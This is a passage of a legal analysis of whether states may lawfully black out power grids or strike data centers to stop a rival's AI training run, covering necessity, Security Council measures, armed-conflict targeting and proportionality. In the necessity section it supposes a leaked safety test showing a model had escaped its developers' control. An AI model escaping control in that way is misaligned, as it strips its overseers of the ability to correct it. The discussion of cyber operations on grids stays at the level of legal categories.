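A treaty doesn't bind a state that stays out of it. If that state trains a powerful model without breaking any other obligation, other states have no legal basis for countermeasures, however dangerous they think the model is. This is a serious weakness, because a government that wanted to keep training would have a good reason not to sign.

Other states could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. They could stop selling chips or withdraw aid. A neighbor that exported electricity to the country could stop, unless a contract or treaty obliged it to continue. That may be the easiest lawful way for a foreign government to reduce a data center's power supply, though few data centers depend on imported electricity.

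### Necessity

A government with no treaty to enforce might plead necessity, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.

The International Law Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. Britain tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The danger was visible, though, and the target was a wrecked ship.

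With AI, the two sides would first dispute whether there was a peril. The peril must be established objectively, and a mere possibility isn't enough. But in the Danube case, the court said a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. A leaked safety test showing that a model had escaped its developers' control would help an attacker's legal case far more than a general argument about superintelligence.

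A blackout would be especially hard to justify under the "only way" condition. If the government could have hacked the cluster instead, the blackout wasn't the only way, even if hacking would have cost more. The blackout would also be more likely to harm an essential interest of the other state.

A state can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. A government whose own companies were racing to build the same technology might fail on this ground, whichever target it attacked. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may owe compensation for the damage, and the plea doesn't make an unlawful use of force lawful.

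### What the Security Council could order

The UN Security Council can act without an AI treaty or a prior breach of international law, but it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can then order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade and communications. The article's list of measures doesn't mention electricity, but it isn't exhaustive. The Council could order all UN members to stop supplying a country's AI projects with chips, fuel or power.

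Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorize military action if it considers non-military measures inadequate. In November 1990, it authorized "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and the coalition acting on that resolution bombed Iraq's power plants. The Council could authorize attacks on a data center in equally general terms, or name the permitted targets.

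The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can each veto such an order in the Security Council, so neither is likely to face one. A project in a smaller country would be easier to act against, unless a permanent member had invested in it. The Council could also side with the victim of a cyberattack. CCDCOE points out that a state whose grid has been hacked can ask the Council to treat the attack as a threat to the peace.

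### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

An attacker with no valid excuse owes compensation for the injury it caused, even if it only wanted to stop a data center. If hackers black out a city and a patient dies because an oxygen machine stops, the death is a foreseeable result of cutting the power. Attacking the grid may be an indirect way to stop a data center, but households lose their electricity as directly as the data center does.

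Attacking the grid therefore makes the attacker responsible for more harm than attacking a data center directly usually would. The attacker is not responsible for harm that is too remote from the attack, and the victim state's negligence can reduce the compensation it receives. If a government gave its diesel to an AI company while hospitals ran out, the attacker could argue that it shouldn't have to pay for all the resulting deaths.

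The same principle applies to an attack on the cluster. Thousands of megawatts of data center load suddenly left the Virginia grid in July 2026, so an attacker could hardly claim that the risk of disturbing a grid this way was unknown. An attacker that caused a blackout by abruptly shutting down a very large cluster on a small grid would probably be responsible for the blackout too.

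## The law of armed conflict: grid and data center as targets

In war, a state may lawfully attack an enemy power plant or data center that contributes to the fighting, as long as it doesn't expect excessive harm to civilians. A training cluster could be a lawful target if the enemy's armed forces use it, or plan to use the model it is training. Blacking out a whole region to stop that cluster would be much harder to justify, because the attacker would have to consider the people who would die without electricity.

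Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia, Ukraine and most other countries have joined it, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The United States accepts the Protocol's definition of a lawful target and its basic protections for civilians as customary law, which binds every state, but interprets some of these rules narrowly.

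### When the rules start to apply

The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, but a conflict can begin without a declaration of war. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis in the American online law journal Just Security, concludes that Iran started armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain simply by bombarding them. A peacetime missile strike on a data center would probably also start an armed conflict, and the law would then apply to the strike itself.

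The law is unsettled on whether a cyberattack alone could start an armed conflict. France doesn't rule this out, but a hack that opened circuit breakers for six hours and broke nothing would be a weak case for saying one had begun. If no armed conflict existed, only the peacetime law on sovereignty, intervention and force would apply.

These rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally. An attacker could obey all of them and still have violated the UN Charter by starting the war.

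### What counts as an attack

The main protections for civilians apply only to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. (The "armed attack" that justifies self-defense is a separate concept.) Bombing a transformer is clearly an attack, but governments disagree about whether a hack that cuts off the power without breaking anything counts as one.

CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* collects states' positions on when a cyber operation counts as an attack. Israel and Denmark say it does only if the attacker should expect death, injury or physical damage. Israel points out that states have never treated economic sanctions or some kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, also counts operations that stop a system from working without physically damaging it.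 Ireland agrees, arguing that hackers could otherwise disable a civilian electricity network without following essential rules that protect civilians.

The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of cyber law, takes a position between these two. Most of its experts thought that a loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts, according to the passage quoted in *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace*. The 2017 edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, keeps this view. France doesn't require physical damage, but a temporary effect counts only if the victim has to act to restore the system.

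The second column of the table describes a six-hour blackout. In the third, the attackers also ruin communication devices at the substations, as happened in Ukraine in 2015.

| What makes it an attack | Breakers opened for six hours | Communication devices ruined too | Cluster shut down, nothing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage, injury or death (Israel, Denmark) | No, unless deaths or damage are foreseeable | Doubtful, if only their software was destroyed | No |
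| Parts that need replacing (Tallinn majority) | No, unless deaths or damage are foreseeable | Yes | No |
| Loss of function (ICRC, Ireland) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of function that the victim has to repair (France) | Yes, if crews have to close the breakers | Yes | Yes, if staff have to repair or reinstall something |

On the French view, hackers who cut the power and then restored it themselves, as the Americans reportedly did in Caracas, might not have carried out an attack.

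Even the narrowest view of what counts as an attack could cover a regional blackout, because Denmark counts foreseeable indirect harm and Israel counts expected deaths. The ICRC's example of indirect harm is a hack of the electricity network that kills patients in intensive care. A planner who knew about the excess deaths in Spain's 2025 blackout could hardly claim to expect no deaths from another.

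Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that 24 states had addressed the meaning of "attack". Twelve took a broad view, six took a narrow one, and six left the question open. Sorting them takes some judgment. For example, New Zealand counts a loss of function as an attack if it is "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which CCDCOE classifies as a broad view and Biggio and Kastelic classify as a narrow one.

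Biggio and Kastelic also consider a hack of a grid that supplies two data centers, one military and one civilian. If the hack deletes data but causes no physical damage, little applies under the narrow view beyond a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The United States doesn't accept even that duty as customary law, though it says such operations should respect the law's general principles. The scenario leaves out the grid's other customers, who would suffer most of the harm in a real blackout.

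### Is the grid a lawful target?

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Every other object is civilian. The law has no intermediate category for objects that people often call "dual-use", such as power grids.

Armies often depend on the public grid. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), an essay on the Duke University blog Lawfire, cites a RAND finding that military bases in the mainland United States get most of their electricity from it. Parts of a large grid will therefore often qualify as military objectives, but each plant or substation has to qualify separately. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* adds that an attack may not meet the definition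 if it is intended to force concessions in negotiations rather than to achieve a military result. The same objection applies to a blackout intended to make a rival stop training AI models.

Stopping a training run doesn't become a military advantage just because the attacker hits the grid instead of the data center. If a substation supplies both an air base and a training cluster, the attacker may count the effect on the air base as a military advantage, but may count the halt in training only if the cluster also contributes to military action.

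If an attacker has a good military reason to black out the air base, it could lawfully cut power to a civilian cluster on the same lines as a side effect. This is the only remaining case in which the grid route could lawfully stop a cluster that the attacker may not hit directly. The advantage at the air base would have to justify all the expected harm to civilians, though lawyers disagree about whether the cluster's lost computing time would count as harm.

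### Is a model in training a contribution to the war?

According to Just Security, a data center that stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI qualifies as a military objective. One that holds only park rangers' personnel records does not, even if the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. The site itself has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between them and its owner isn't enough.

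A cluster that is still training a model may be a lawful target because of the model's intended use. A munitions factory is a lawful target even while its shells are unfinished. If a defense ministry has ordered a model for the current war, the cluster training it is in much the same position.

The comparison between grid and data center is weaker when the data center is training a general-purpose model that the armed forces might or might not use. A target's contribution to military action must be "actual and discernible", according to a Harvard manual on air warfare quoted by Just Security, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat the site as civilian. An attack early in a training run causes the longest delay, but military use may also be hardest to prove then. Once the model is finished and running elsewhere, having trained it no longer makes the cluster a target.

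The US Defense Department's law of war manual doesn't require the military advantage from an attack to be immediate, but it excludes an advantage that is "merely hypothetical or speculative". A government that feared superintelligence could argue that no military advantage is greater than stopping a rival from getting it first, but a forecast about future AI would probably fail the manual's test. Evidence that an unfinished model was already designing weapons for the enemy's army would make a much stronger case.

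The United States also claims a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic ones. Lawfire defends this view but calls it controversial, and many states require a closer link to the fighting. If the American view is right, an enemy could use it to justify attacks on American AI companies whose revenue or products support the war effort.

The legality of the Amazon strikes depends on facts that outsiders may not have. Iran said it struck the data centers to find out how they supported the enemy, but Just Security argues that an attacker has to establish this before striking. It found no public evidence that any military used these sites, and notes that the United States generally requires cloud companies to keep US military data in the country or on US bases. If no armed forces were using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

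If Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers were lawful, Amazon could probably not claim compensation from Iran. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, cites a 1923 ruling against a British company whose telegraph cables the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War. The tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war, partly because the company had to carry Spanish government messages. The ruling would not help Iran much if the data centers were purely civilian.

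### Which deaths count

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Inconvenience to civilians doesn't count in this comparison. A Just Security article argues that Iran could have ignored the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their banking data, unless it eventually caused physical harm such as severe hunger.

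Governments and lawyers disagree about whether to count deaths that follow later from a loss of power. The US manual counts hospital patients who die very soon after an attack on a power plant, but excludes "remote harms". The ICRC counts indirect effects more broadly. Both views count the death of someone whose oxygen machine stops on the first night. The death of a child who drinks contaminated water weeks later would probably count under the ICRC's view, but perhaps not under the US manual.

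Local conditions also affect how much civilian harm an attacker should expect. In July 2026, the Center for Human Rights in Iran warned in *Civilians Must Be Protected At All Times During War* that people in southern Iran already faced extreme heat, widespread power outages and severe water shortages. An attacker who knew this would have to expect more deaths from a blackout there than from the same blackout in mild weather.

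Suppose an attacker blacks out a region of two million people to stop a cluster that is a lawful target. If the cluster has 48 hours of diesel, a 12-hour blackout would not delay the training, but it would kill about seven people at the death rate estimated for Spain. Unless the blackout also affected other military objectives, those deaths would be excessive because the attacker would gain nothing. A 72-hour blackout would delay the training by about 36 hours (24 without power and 12 restarting) and kill about 22 people at New York's rate. The law gives no formula for weighing a delay against deaths, but the attacker would have to explain what military difference those 36 hours would make. The advantage would be smaller still if the company could continue the run elsewhere.

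An attacker planning a direct strike has to consider the staff, the neighbors and anyone who depends on the data center's services. If the building also holds civilian servers, the United States and Israel treat it as one target and don't count the loss of those servers separately. The ICRC would count the loss of any servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. This dispute mostly doesn't arise for a cluster used only for AI training.

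### Does Article 57(3) favor the cluster?

If an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires it to choose the one that endangers civilians least. This usually means targeting the cluster rather than a regional grid. If shutting down either would stop the training for a day, and the attacker can reach both, it has to spare the grid.

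The rule can instead favor attacking a substation that serves only the cluster, since a missile aimed at the data center could kill its staff. Article 57(3) doesn't apply if the two attacks would bring very different military advantages, for instance because a strike would destroy the chips and a blackout would only pause them. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, which could mean disabling equipment temporarily instead of destroying it.

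An attacker might also argue that it had no real choice because the cluster was underground or well defended. The United States has stressed that the duty isn't absolute and depends on the mission and the risk to its own forces. Lack of choice is probably the best legal argument for attacking the grid instead, but the blackout would still have to be proportionate. A state that doesn't consider opening breakers an attack might also say that the rule didn't apply, because it concerns attacks.

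Biggio and Kastelic suggest that Article 57(3) may require an attacker to target only data, if that would endanger civilians least. This depends on whether data is an "object" in the legal sense. Seven of the 11 states that have taken up the question lean toward saying it is, two say it isn't, and two are undecided. If data is an object, deleting a military model's checkpoints might be preferable to attacking the building or the grid.

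### Nuclear plants and remote sites

Article 56 prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this protection only if it regularly provides significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Supplying power to a cluster that trains a commercial model would hardly count as such support.

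Article 56 of Additional Protocol I also protects military objectives near a nuclear power station, so a computing cluster beside a reactor might be covered. But the Protocol also requires states to try to avoid placing military objectives there, and the United States isn't bound by Article 56. Lawfire argues that an attacker could stop a nuclear plant from supplying electricity without breaching the reactor. Some danger would remain, because a reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down.

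States also have to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, as far as feasible, to protect their own civilians. This is a good reason to put a cluster with military uses at a remote site with its own substation, where an attacker could stop it without blacking out a town. Isolation puts the defender at a disadvantage, because an attack that endangers fewer civilians is easier to justify, but the law forbids a state to use civilians as a shield.

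Just Security also recommends keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea has a separate data center for sensitive defense documents, and when North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, they didn't affect civilian services.

### From Belgrade to Tehran

A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal and advised her in 2000 not to open an investigation. It thought the law was too unclear in some cases and that investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence in others. None of the five incidents it examined most closely was an attack on the electricity supply, so its advice is weak evidence that NATO's attacks on the grid were lawful.

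In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity supply. They include former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and General Valery Gerasimov, whom the court accused of war crimes for targeting the grid in midwinter, according to Dawn's *When do attacks on civilian installations amount to war crimes?* The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where a site might have been a military objective. The warrants are not convictions, and Russia denies committing war crimes.

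Russia, China and the United States don't belong to the International Criminal Court. The court can normally act only if the crime takes place in a country that accepts its jurisdiction, or if the accused comes from one. If China blacked out part of the United States to stop an AI project, or the United States did the same to China, the court would probably have no jurisdiction.

In the spring of 2026, President Trump repeatedly threatened to destroy all of Iran's power plants if it didn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz or agree to a deal. Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the Tallinn Manual, called one of his posts "clearly a threat of unlawful action", according to KBSI's *Trump statements about Iran raise questions about international law*. Schmitt accepted that a plant supplying a military base could be a target if the harm to civilians wasn't disproportionate. Michael Waltz, the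 American ambassador to the UN, defended the threats by saying that Iran's armed forces also used the infrastructure.

Just Security answers that this might justify attacking some plants but not all of them, and questions what military advantage an attacker would gain from destroying the tenth plant, or the last. Even Lawfire, which had defended strikes on the power plants in March, titled an April essay *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026). The threats resumed in July after a ceasefire broke down, according to Human Rights Watch's *US, Iran Threaten Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure* (2026).

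Lawfire's other justification is reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy obey the law of war. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but that ban doesn't bind the United States. Lawfire argues that strikes on the power plants could be a reprisal for Iran's attacks on neutral ships. Just Security objects that Trump wanted to force Iran to accept a deal, which isn't a valid purpose for a reprisal. Training an AI model doesn't violate the law of war, so a government couldn't use reprisal to justify a blackout intended to stop the training.
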